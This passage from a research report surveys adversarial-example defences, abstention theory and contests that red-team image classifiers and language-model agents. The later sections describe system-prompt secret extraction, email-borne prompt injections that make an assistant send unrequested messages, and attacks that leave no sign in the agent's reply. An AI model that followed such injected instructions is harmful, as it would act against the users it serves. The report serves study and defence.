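Defences that change during use would be fast enough to enter. If the underlying classifier takes 10 milliseconds per picture, even the slowest defence in the table takes about five seconds, and the draft allows a minute. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising, and suggest that the extra work might become an advantage if the attacker had to do more of it than the defender.

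### Rapid patching and a score that would reward it

A simpler way to change a model is to correct each mistake soon after someone exploits it, much as Gmail's scan for known malware can block further copies of a file. Under the 2018 rules, a patch always comes too late because the mistake that prompts it has already broken the defence. The team can enter the corrected model as a new defence, but that model must also last 90 days, and attackers can download and study it too.

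A contest that wanted to reward patching could count the damage. The organisers would run each defence as a service, let attackers send it $m$ queries, and report the number of clear mistakes per thousand:

$$D=\frac{1000}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } j \text{ is a confident mistake}].$$

Suppose a classifier errs on a share $r$ of ordinary pictures. An attacker needs $1/r$ queries on average to find a mistake, and can then repeat it $d$ times before the defender blocks it and he has to start again. Each round takes $1/r+d$ queries and produces $1+d$ wrong answers, so in the long run

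$$D=1000\cdot\frac{1+d}{1/r+d}.$$

For an error rate of 2%, the results differ widely:

| Defence | What the attacker does | Mistakes per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Repeats the first mistake, with 10,000 queries in all | 995 |
| Patch after 1,000 repeats | Repeats each mistake until the patch, then searches again | 953 |
| Patch after 100 repeats | The same | 673 |
| Patch after 10 repeats | The same | 183 |
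| Memorisation | Sends a new photograph every time | 20 |
| Memorisation | Sends mistakes collected on his own copy | 1,000 |

Every row would count as a loss under the 2018 contest's rules. The damage score differs between rows, and it shows why Goodfellow expected defences to need several parts. With a patch after 100 repeats, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.1% reduces the damage from 673 to 92 per thousand. For a fixed model, the same improvement only delays the attack. This assumes that each patch removes one mistake. A patch would do better if it also corrected similar pictures, and worse if it made the model worse on other pictures.

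The organisers could test whether an attacker's knowledge becomes outdated by publishing the model's weights once, on the first day, and measuring the damage every week. If attackers started with a large stock of the model's mistakes and only 10% still worked after a month, the score would fall from 1,000 to about 100. The same defence would probably lose within a day in the 2018 contest, because seven submissions would give an attacker a better than even chance of success.

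The score would need a second part to stop a model from abstaining on everything. The organisers could mix honest queries into the traffic, including the duplicates that real users send, and require the model to label at least 80% of them. They would have to do this during the attack, because an attacker may be able to make a defence with a memory refuse other people's pictures. Judging need not take much more work than in the original design, because people would have to judge each picture only once, even if the attacker sent exact copies of it many times.

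## Can a classifier learn to abstain on inputs it would get wrong?

A model that abstained on every input it would otherwise mislabel would make no confident mistakes, whatever images the attacker chose. The 2018 contest lets defenders attempt this, provided that the model still labels about 80% of clean images. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that abstaining can keep mistakes rare even when the attacker may send any input, if the learning algorithm sees the attacker's inputs before it decides which ones to label. However, even rare mistakes would fail the contest, and in practice attackers have repeatedly broken programs that try to recognise adversarial inputs.

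### Trading coverage for accuracy

A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to label. It answers $h(x)$ when $x$ is in $S$ and abstains otherwise. If honest inputs come from a distribution $P$ and $f(x)$ is the correct label of $x$, its two scores are

$$\text{coverage}=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\in S],\qquad \text{error}=\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\neq f(x)\mid x\in S].$$

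The usual way to choose $S$ is to compute a confidence score for each input and keep the inputs above some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers the error if the model's mistakes tend to have low scores. Chow studied this method for character recognition in 1957.

Learning to abstain works very well on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain, on eight handwritten letters. It labelled 79% of new letters of the same kind and got 0.02% of those wrong. A simple network that always gave a label got 1.3% wrong, though its design also differed. Someone sending SelectiveNet ordinary letters would find a mistake about once in every 5,000 answers on average.

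A contest that allows no confident mistakes requires an error of exactly zero. Rivest and Sloan studied this requirement in 1988, asking for classifiers that make no errors on test inputs and rarely abstain. In 1990, Kivinen proved that even without an attacker, meeting it can take exponentially many training examples for a task as simple as learning a rectangle from evenly spread points.

### Why the algorithm has to see the attacker's inputs

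Some abstention is unavoidable if the attacker may send any input. For example, if every training example is the same picture, the algorithm has no basis for labelling the other pictures an attacker will send.

Abstention alone isn't enough, because a rule fixed in advance will miss some mistakes, and an attacker can repeat them. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on images of eight letters. For each letter, the attacker found one example that a trained classifier misread and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel in each by at most 4 steps out of 256. These copies made up half of a test set of 48,000 images. SelectiveNet abstained only slightly more often than on ordinary letters, and its error rate rose to 76.78%. That figure makes sense only as the error rate on the copies, since they were only half of the test set.

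Each copy looks like a normal letter, but 3,000 nearly identical ones are suspicious as a group. An algorithm that receives the whole test set at once can detect the group. This approach is called transductive learning, in which an algorithm learns from a labelled training set together with the unlabelled inputs it must classify.

The simplest example in the paper is learning an interval on a line. A number's correct label is positive if the number lies between two unknown endpoints, $a$ and $b$, and negative otherwise. Suppose the training set has negative examples at 1, 2, 3 and 9, and positive ones at 5 and 7. Then $a$ must lie between 3 and 5, and $b$ between 7 and 9. An algorithm that abstains in those two gaps can label every other number with certainty, so no attacker can make it err.

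This reduces coverage only slightly. A new honest input can fall into one of the gaps only if, among all $n+1$ points, it is the nearest to an endpoint on one side. At most four points meet this condition, so the chance is at most $4/(n+1)$, or 0.4% with 1,000 training examples.

The problem is harder when the training set has no positive examples. The whole interval then lies in one gap, either between two neighbouring training points or beyond the outermost ones, and the algorithm can't tell where. An attacker who knows the interval can send all his inputs from inside it. To limit the mistakes, the algorithm abstains in every gap that contains more than a chosen number $k$ of test inputs, and labels everything else negative. If it doesn't abstain in the gap containing the interval, it makes at most $k$ mistakes.

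The attacker can still do harm by crowding gaps that contain no positive numbers, which makes the algorithm abstain on honest inputs. With $n$ test inputs he can put more than $k$ into fewer than $n/k$ gaps. There are about $n$ gaps, so if they hold similar shares of the honest inputs, he can spoil a share of roughly $1/k$. For a million training examples and a million test inputs, the choice of $k$ has these effects:

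| $k$ | Most mistakes possible | Honest inputs the attacker can block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all |
| 100 | 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 0.01% |

The two rates are equal when $k/n=1/k$, which gives $k=\sqrt n$ and a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for both. Real gaps differ in size, which makes the result somewhat worse. With $k=0$ the algorithm makes no mistakes, but only because it abstains on every input not in the training set.

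### The algorithm and its guarantee

The general theorem replaces intervals with any family $C$ of classifiers with limited flexibility, as measured by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension $d$. A family shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible way of labelling them, and $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals have $d=2$ because they can label any two points in all four ways, but no interval labels the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative.

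The algorithm first receives $n$ training examples from $P$ with correct labels and chooses $h$. Nature then draws $n$ honest test inputs from $P$. The attacker knows the training set, the correct rule $f$, the classifier $h$ and the algorithm's code, and may replace as many of the test inputs as he likes with anything he likes. Only then does the algorithm, which Goldwasser and colleagues call Rejectron, choose $S$:

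1. It picks from $C$ the classifier $h$ that makes the fewest errors on the training set.
2. It starts with an $S$ that contains every possible input.
3. It searches $C$ for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many test inputs in $S$ as possible.
4. If the rival disagrees on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the algorithm removes from $S$ every input on which the two classifiers differ and goes back to step 3. Otherwise it stops.

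Step 3 needs only ordinary training. The algorithm labels the test inputs with the opposite of what $h$ predicts, gives each training example more weight than all the test inputs combined, and trains on both sets. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so the algorithm runs for fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

Few mistakes remain because the correct rule $f$ is a possible rival to $h$. Since $h$ makes no errors on the training set, $f$ agrees with it there. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs in $S$, $f$ would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

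The algorithm rejects few honest test inputs because it never removes a training example from $S$. Honest test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a rule built from a limited family of classifiers is unlikely to accept every training example yet reject many new ones.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs that get a wrong label and the share of the original honest inputs that fall outside $S$ are both at most

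$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2(2n)}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

This holds whatever the attacker does. The second share is measured over the honest inputs before the attacker replaces any, because no useful algorithm can be guaranteed to label most of a test set that the attacker has filled with nonsense.

A companion theorem shows that if the attacker's inputs come from a fixed distribution, the same $S$ also works on new inputs from that distribution, with a slightly weaker bound. The guarantee for the original test set still holds if the attacker adds correctly labelled examples to the training data, as long as the $n$ existing examples remain. A defender could therefore train on old attack images without losing this guarantee.

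Goldwasser and colleagues tried a much simpler version on the letters. They trained one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstained on any input that clearly looked like a test input. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on the attacked test set and rejected few ordinary letters.

### Thousands of permitted mistakes

With $d=10$, a million training examples and a million test inputs, the full formula permits about 20,500 mistakes. Without its constants and logarithms, the bound is $\sqrt{10/1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.32%. That is about 3,200 mistakes, and one mistake on a clear image would lose the contest.

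Defenders in the contest may abstain more than this, on about a fifth of clean pictures, and a version of the theorem lets them trade abstentions for accuracy. For any chosen $\epsilon$, the share of mistakes is at most $\epsilon$, and the share of honest inputs lost is at most

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{2d}{\epsilon}\log_2(2n)+\log_2\frac1\delta\right).$$

Setting the second share to 20% leaves a bound of about 2,100 mistakes. More data doesn't reduce that number. With a billion training examples and a billion test inputs, the bound rises to about 3,100, although this is a far smaller share of the inputs. Ruling out mistakes entirely would require $\epsilon$ below $1/n$, and the formula would then allow the algorithm to reject everything.

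These are upper limits, so the algorithm may do better. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some families no algorithm can push the sum of the two rates below a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the theorem is close to the best possible for balancing the two rates. This lower bound doesn't rule out a winning entry for birds and bicycles, because a model that never errs and abstains on 20% of clean pictures has a sum of 20%, far above the bound.

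The numbers improve if the attacker is weaker. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) also lets the algorithm see the test inputs in advance, but its attacker, unlike the contest's, may only change each honest input within set limits. The algorithm can then label every input and get a share of about $d\log(2n)/n$ wrong, or roughly 200 mistakes in the same example. This requires some classifier in the family to withstand a larger set of changes than the attacker may make, with twice the radius if the set is a norm ball.

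The contest also differs in timing, because Rejectron needs the whole test set before it chooses $S$, whereas contest images arrive over 90 days. The organisers collect attacks weekly, so a defence could in principle treat each week's images as a batch, although the draft doesn't provide for this. Twenty teams using their full allowance would send 1,400 images a week, and with $d=10$ the simplified bound permits about 118 mistakes among them. An attacker could also send only one image that week. A single image can't form a suspicious group, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a batch of one.

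Deep networks may not satisfy the assumptions either. The family $C$ must contain the correct rule, the rule must stay the same after training, and the algorithm must find the classifier in $C$ with the fewest errors. Nobody knows whether a given architecture contains a perfect rule for birds and bicycles, and training does not guarantee finding the classifier with the fewest errors. The VC dimension of a neural network also generally grows with its number of parameters, which is often in the millions. The contest's dataset has 30,000 pictures, so the simplified bound exceeds 100% as soon as $d$ exceeds 30,000. The algorithm might still work with deep networks, for reasons the theorem does not cover.

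If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of $\eta$ on both the training and test distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that the rates of mistakes and false rejections will both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta=0.1\%$, this limit is about 1.1%, or 11 times $\eta$.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) points out that having the whole test set in advance is often unrealistic, and proposes a version in which $T$ inputs arrive one at a time. Each input is either drawn clean from $P$ or inserted by the attacker, and the algorithm never finds out which. The algorithm gives a label or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Every wrong label counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the algorithm only if the input was clean.

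If the algorithm knows $P$, it can do well. It keeps the version space $V$, the set of all classifiers in the family that fit the labels seen so far. A new input splits $V$ into the classifiers that label it 0 and those that label it 1. If both parts are large, the algorithm abstains. If only one is large, it predicts that part's label. If that label is wrong, the algorithm discards the large part, so each mistake shrinks $V$ considerably.

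The difficulty is to measure how large a part is. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, use

$$\Theta_\beta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V),$$

where $\rho_k(V)$ is the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ random clean inputs, and $\beta$ is a number the user chooses. This quantity starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$, can't fall below 1, and shrinks to at most three quarters of its value with each mistake. It follows that

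$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}.$$

The chance of abstaining on a clean input is at most $2/\beta$. With $d=10$ and a million inputs, setting $\beta$ to a million gives at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions on clean inputs. If the algorithm may abstain on 20% of clean inputs, it can use $\beta=10$ and make at most 83 mistakes, however long the stream lasts. The bound on mistakes can't go below 38 without the bound on abstentions exceeding 100%.

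That is much closer to what the contest requires than the batch theorem is, but nobody knows the distribution of natural pictures. Goel and colleagues assumed that the algorithm could look up exact facts about $P$, such as shattering probabilities. Estimating these facts from samples in the obvious way would take on the order of $T$ to a power of about $d$ samples, which is $10^{60}$ in this example if the power is exactly $d$.

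The problem is provably harder when the algorithm does not know $P$. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) constructs a family with $d=1$ for which mistakes and wrong abstentions together must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt T$. The stream has about $\sqrt T$ blocks, each of which looks as if it came from its own clean distribution. Only one block is clean, and the algorithm cannot tell which. If it labels inputs freely, it errs in many blocks, but if it abstains freely, it also abstains throughout the clean block.

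*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm that works for every family of finite VC dimension when $P$ is unknown. When its bounds on the two kinds of error are balanced, both grow like $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 for a million inputs, ignoring other factors. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to $\sqrt{dT}$ and proved that no algorithm can do better in general. For $d=10$ and a million inputs, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 3,200, the same as in the batch theorem.

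Both results assume an oblivious attacker, who fixes all inputs before the stream begins, but contest attackers would learn from each week's results. Yu and Blanchard left the general case open for such adaptive attackers, and Blanchard and colleagues have bounds only for families with extra structure. One of these families is linear classifiers, which divide a space of $p$ dimensions with a flat boundary. Their bound on wrong abstentions is proportional to $p^5T^{1-\alpha}\log^5T$, where a larger $\alpha$ permits more mistakes. Even with $p=2$ and no hidden constant, this exceeds a million for a stream of a million inputs, so it guarantees nothing at that length. The bound grows with $p$, and a small colour photograph has more than 100,000 dimensions.

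The sequential theory also assumes that one classifier in the family fits every label. Edelman and Goel cite 2025 work by Heinzler that begins to relax this assumption.

### Detectors and the attacks that broke them

Most practical work has taken the more direct approach of using a detector, a test that flags an input as adversarial so that the model can abstain. These detectors examine each input by itself, often by checking whether the network's internal signals look unusual, while query-history detectors compare an input with earlier ones.

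Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten such proposals in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and got past all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which detector was in use. The detectors relied on properties that only particular attacks produced, though their inventors believed all adversarial examples shared them. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector.

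*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to recognise implausible claims without devising a new attack. A detector is robust around a clean picture $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label and, for any picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

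The new classifier receives a picture $\hat x$ that the attacker has moved by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier uses its label. If not, the classifier searches all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough. Whatever picture $x'$ it finds has the right label, since

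$$\text{dist}(x,x')\le \text{dist}(x,\hat x)+\text{dist}(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

Engineers use the same idea in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ if it abstains whenever some picture within $\epsilon/2$ of the input would get a different label. Abstention can therefore at most double the distance at which a classifier is robust.

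The search through all nearby pictures is far too slow to run, so nobody can use the construction to build a practical classifier. Its value is as a check on claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier much more robust than any that researchers had managed to build. Five of the claims show the pattern:

| Dataset and norm | Distance claimed for the detector | Accuracy claimed, with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
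|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L^2$ | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, $L^2$ | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, $L^\infty$ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, $L^\infty$ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, $L^\infty$ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Only the fourth claim is modest enough to be unsurprising. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors against a few fixed attacks and assumed the results would hold for others. One detector for MNIST digits was tested against adaptive attacks, but its claimed robustness extended to a distance of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can turn one digit into another, so the attacks in the test must have been weak. Stronger attacks had already broken several of the 14 by the time Tramèr wrote.

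Defences with proofs of robustness fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier he considered had a proven accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

Tramèr's proof needs a true measure of distance, so it does not directly cover attackers who may send any image. However, a model that made no confident mistakes on clear images would be a robust detector around every clean picture it labelled, at any distance where the altered pictures remained clear. Tramèr's construction would turn it into a slow classifier that was robust at half that distance on at least 80% of clean pictures. A winning entry would therefore also be an advance in robust classification, unless such classifiers for birds and bicycles already exist.

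The equivalence between detecting and classifying has been proved, but the difficulty of both has only been observed. Nobody has shown that a robust classifier for photographs is impossible, and human vision suggests that one can exist. Tramèr is sceptical about detectors partly because he assumes that unlimited computing time alone would not make robust classification easy. He cites evidence that the main limit is a shortage of training data, but acknowledges that the question is open.

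## How have later contests been designed, and what did they find?

In 2021, when the main phase of the 2018 contest had still not opened, researchers at Alibaba, Tsinghua University and elsewhere held a contest for unrestricted attacks on images. The larger public contests since then have tested language models, and attackers may send any text. Nearly all of these contests accept only attacks, so they show how defences chosen by the organisers fail, but not what defenders could build if they were competing for a prize.

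### Unrestricted attacks on ImageNet

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in three rounds. The organisers picked 15,000 photographs that their target models classified correctly, 15 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Teams altered the photographs to make the models misclassify them. Each round used 5,000 photographs. The second round lasted only seven days and used larger models than the first.

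A program scored the first two rounds with a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$S=100\times S_{\text{ASR}}\times S_{\text{FID}}\times S_{\text{LPIPS}}.$$

The first is the attack success rate, the share of pictures that fooled the models. The second falls as the altered pictures, taken together, look less like natural photographs. The third depends on a perceptual distance between each altered picture and its original, which a neural network computes. If $c$ is that distance, limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.7, then

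$$S_{\text{LPIPS}}=\sqrt{1-2(c-0.2)}.$$

The third number is zero at a distance of 0.7, which makes the whole score zero. Chen and colleagues added it to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online. It also gave attackers less freedom than the 2018 proposal, where a new photograph of a heron counts as much as an altered one.

Twenty teams reached the last round, ten by score and ten on the recommendation of experts. They handed in their programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 pictures that nobody had seen. Five people then compared each successful attack image with its original. A majority vote decided whether picture $i$ still showed the same thing ($s_i$ is 1 if it did and 0 if not), and the average of their marks gave its visual quality $q_i$, up to 5. If $W$ is the set of pictures that fooled the target models, the final score was

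$$\frac15\sum_{i\in W}s_i\,q_i,$$

so a perfect attack would have earned 5,000 points. About 100 teams made 3,007 submissions, and the top ten won prizes. These were the first five:

| Team | Pictures that fooled the models, round 1 | Round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87.0% | 82.8% | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.1% | 76.0% | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8% | 76.6% | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.1% | 80.0% | 1,816 |
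| fangzheng00 | 78.3% | 80.0% | 1,805 |

Human scoring changed the order. Advers had led these five in the first round but finished fourth, and GoodAdv finished second after having the lowest success rate of the five in both early rounds. Chen and colleagues credit GoodAdv's rise to the good visual quality of its pictures. That doesn't fit the account from the winning team, AdvRandom, which reports an average quality of 2.85 for its own pictures and 2.3 for GoodAdv's. Combined with the final scores, those figures imply that GoodAdv fooled the models on about 92% of the pictures and AdvRandom on about 78%, so GoodAdv may have come second by fooling the models more often.

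The winning team included Hongyang Zhang, who had also worked on the TRADESv2 entry in the 2018 warm-up. Although the contest allowed unrestricted attacks, the team's program used a norm-ball attack that never changed a pixel value by more than 64 steps out of 255. Its norm ball was up to four times as wide as the largest in the 2017 competition. The scoring favoured this approach because it rewarded attackers for staying close to the original image.

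Entrants could submit attacks but not defences. The targets were standard networks with some padding and blurring added to make them slightly harder to fool. The results rank the attackers but give little indication of how a classifier built to resist them would have done.

### Why do language-model contests meet the same problem?

A language model accepts any text, and researchers have no useful norm ball for text because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Contests mostly deal with two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody other than the user tries to redirect the model, for example through an email that the model reads for the user. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which can send messages, run programs or spend money.

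Somebody then has to decide whether an attack worked, as Brown and colleagues' judges would have done for birds and bicycles. Many organisers avoid this by hiding a secret string or naming one forbidden action, so that a program can check whether the string comes out or the action takes place. Like the norm ball for images, this lets a computer do the scoring, but it doesn't limit what the attacker may send. It works only for the planted target. Whether a long answer gives dangerous help is a matter of judgement, for which organisers must rely on people or another language model. Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that such automatic judges can be fooled, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

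The test set attack has a counterpart for language models, since an attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it again. Unlike a misread photograph, the prompt may also work for other purposes. In a large 2025 contest, one prompt template with a blank for the harmful request succeeded on 58% of the tested goals against one Google model and on 33% against two models from other companies. Repeating a prompt is slightly less reliable than repeating a picture, because many language models choose their words partly at random and may refuse the second time.

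Refusal plays the part of abstention, so a contest for defenders needs some equivalent of a minimum coverage.

### Teams on both sides at SaTML 2024

The contest closest to the 2018 proposal took place at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that 163 teams registered. Each could defend, attack or do both. The "flag" was a random six-character string in the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before the user's first message.

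A defence had up to three parts: further instructions in the system prompt, a short program that edited the model's replies, and a second language model that edited them again. Teams built defences for two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The organisers tested each defence on ordinary requests unrelated to the secret, to exclude any that made the model refuse everything. Of 72 defences from 39 teams, 44 passed.

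The attackers had no access to the inner workings of a defence. They could first talk to it as much as they liked while it guarded practice secrets. In the scored stage the secret was fixed and a team could guess it only ten times. If a team used $c$ conversations in the scored stage, earned a speed bonus $b$ of up to 200 points, and $n$ teams in all extracted the same secret, it received

$$\big(\max(0,\,1050-50c)+b\big)\times 0.85^{\,n}.$$

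The last factor made hard defences worth more points. A team that was first to break a defence, and did so in three conversations, earned 935 points if no other team broke it but only 217 if nine others did. The shared prizes in the 2018 draft similarly reduced the reward for finding a flaw that many others also found.

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. They extracted the right secret in 5,461 of their 137,063 conversations (4%). Only 35 of the 65 attacking teams extracted any secret.

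The organisers still paid defenders, because they ranked each defence by how few teams had broken it. The top three teams on each side won cash and a travel grant. Under the 2018 rules, nobody would have won the defender prize. This ranking guarantees a winner, which gives people a reason to enter, but the winning defence may still be weak. Two teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, finished in the top three on both sides, which suggests that the skills overlap.

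All three winning defences put false secrets in the system prompt alongside the real one. These decoys help when an attacker has few guesses, but they don't make the model any better at keeping a secret, and Debenedetti and colleagues describe them as a way to sidestep the problem. The researchers are also pessimistic about filters. The defenders knew which six characters they had to protect, and attackers still got the information out in other forms. Attackers could keep trying until something got past a filter that the defenders could not change.

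The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes. The organisers had to change the rules several times during the contest, even though its two-sided design was much simpler than the 2018 one.

### Attackers who know the defences: LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that reads and summarises a user's email. Participants wrote an email to the user to try to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. To succeed, the email had to be among those the assistant read, get past the defences, and cause the right action with the right details. A program checked each step. The organisers supplied all the defences, and prizes depended on a task's difficulty and how early a team solved it.

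The organisers told attackers how each defence worked, with references to papers and, where possible, the trained models. Attackers did not see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact names of its tools. They did learn which steps each email had completed, and there was no penalty for failed attempts.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and combined four situations, two language models and five defences into 40 tasks. The first defence was a classifier for suspicious text. The second, spotlighting, marked the emails as data and told the model not to follow instructions in them. The third, TaskTracker, used the model's internal signals to detect whether an email had changed the model's task. The fourth used a language model to judge each email, and the fifth combined the other four.

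Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the share of successful emails is a poor measure of a defence, because a team may send hundreds of failed emails while working on one task and then reuse the solution elsewhere. They prefer to count the teams that eventually succeeded. The table gives the share of teams that did so against GPT-4o-mini in the fourth situation, where the email also had to extract a figure from another message. The last column covers only successful teams, across the whole first phase.

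| Defence | Teams that got through | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not compared |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | not compared |

Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 emails in this phase completed every step. In a later test on 25,323 emails that had triggered the forbidden action, the best combinations of detectors caught 99.8%. They missed roughly 50 emails, and an attacker who knew one of them could send it to many people.

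The second phase, in March and April 2025, resembled a test of rapid patching. The organisers added a blocklist that rejected attacks from the first phase and paraphrases of them, updated the detectors, and rewrote the judge's instructions. This time no email got past the combined defences when they protected GPT-4o-mini.

That is the closest any of these contests came to an unbroken defence, but it is hard to say what achieved it, because Abdelnabi and colleagues made all the changes at once and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. The second phase lasted five weeks and drew 90,916 emails over 24 tasks, about a quarter as many as before, so part of the result may reflect less effort. The attackers had not become worse, however. When the organisers ran the second phase's attacks through the original text classifier, it caught only 43% of them, compared with 60% of those from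 the first phase.

Nasr and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about stacked defences, which their attacks continued to bypass. This is probably because they had more information to work with. Their automated search against detectors used each detector's confidence score to improve its text step by step, whereas participants in LLMail-Inject could not read the assistant's replies.

Old attacks, replayed unchanged, also worked on models outside the contest. They succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 set to high reasoning. Meta SecAlign, a model its developers trained specifically against prompt injection, failed 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from a few templates, while the contest collected 208,095 different texts from 839 people.

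### Large contests against agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs a website where people compete to make language models misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest the company held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents built on 22 models break their stated rules in 44 simulated situations, such as shopping or handling medical records. The organisers hid the names of the models and released new tasks each week.

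The prizes totalled $171,800 and rewarded the number of breaks, speed and being first. An AI system judged each attempt immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. They made every model fail on every kind of behaviour that the organisers had targeted. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct conversation.

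The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attack made models fail on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attacks the figure approached 100% for most models. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more robust. Zou and colleagues found that attacks which worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so the discovery of one attack can endanger many products.

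In a successor contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, as a new condition, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. For most tasks, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion; an attack had to score above 7 on all of them. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

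Attackers saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would seldom know so much. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, so they could not adapt to its response within a conversation. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fairer, so the results may not hold for the products people use.

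Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). These rates depend on who attacked each model and how hard they tried, although most models faced between 130 and 160 different people.

A seventeenfold difference is large against an attacker who gets only one try, but it shrinks if a successful attack can be repeated. Under Goodfellow's formula for the test set attack, an attacker with 10,000 attempts needs about 200 to find a first success against the stronger model and about 12 against the weaker one. If each discovery then worked every time, the attacker would succeed in 98.0% of attempts against the stronger model and 99.9% against the weaker one. Real models would resist more of these attempts, because they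 don't always respond to the same text in the same way and their owners can intervene.

The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end of the contest. Dziemian and colleagues therefore did not see the slowdown that Maillart and colleagues had found in software bounties, possibly because participants could adapt one success to another task or model. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on several families of models. Participants would probably have found more breaks of the same kinds in a longer contest, which is a reason not to treat the total as a count of separate weaknesses.

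Because fixed sets of attacks soon become outdated, Gray Swan has repeated this contest with new tasks and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a language model from the company Reflection, reports six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

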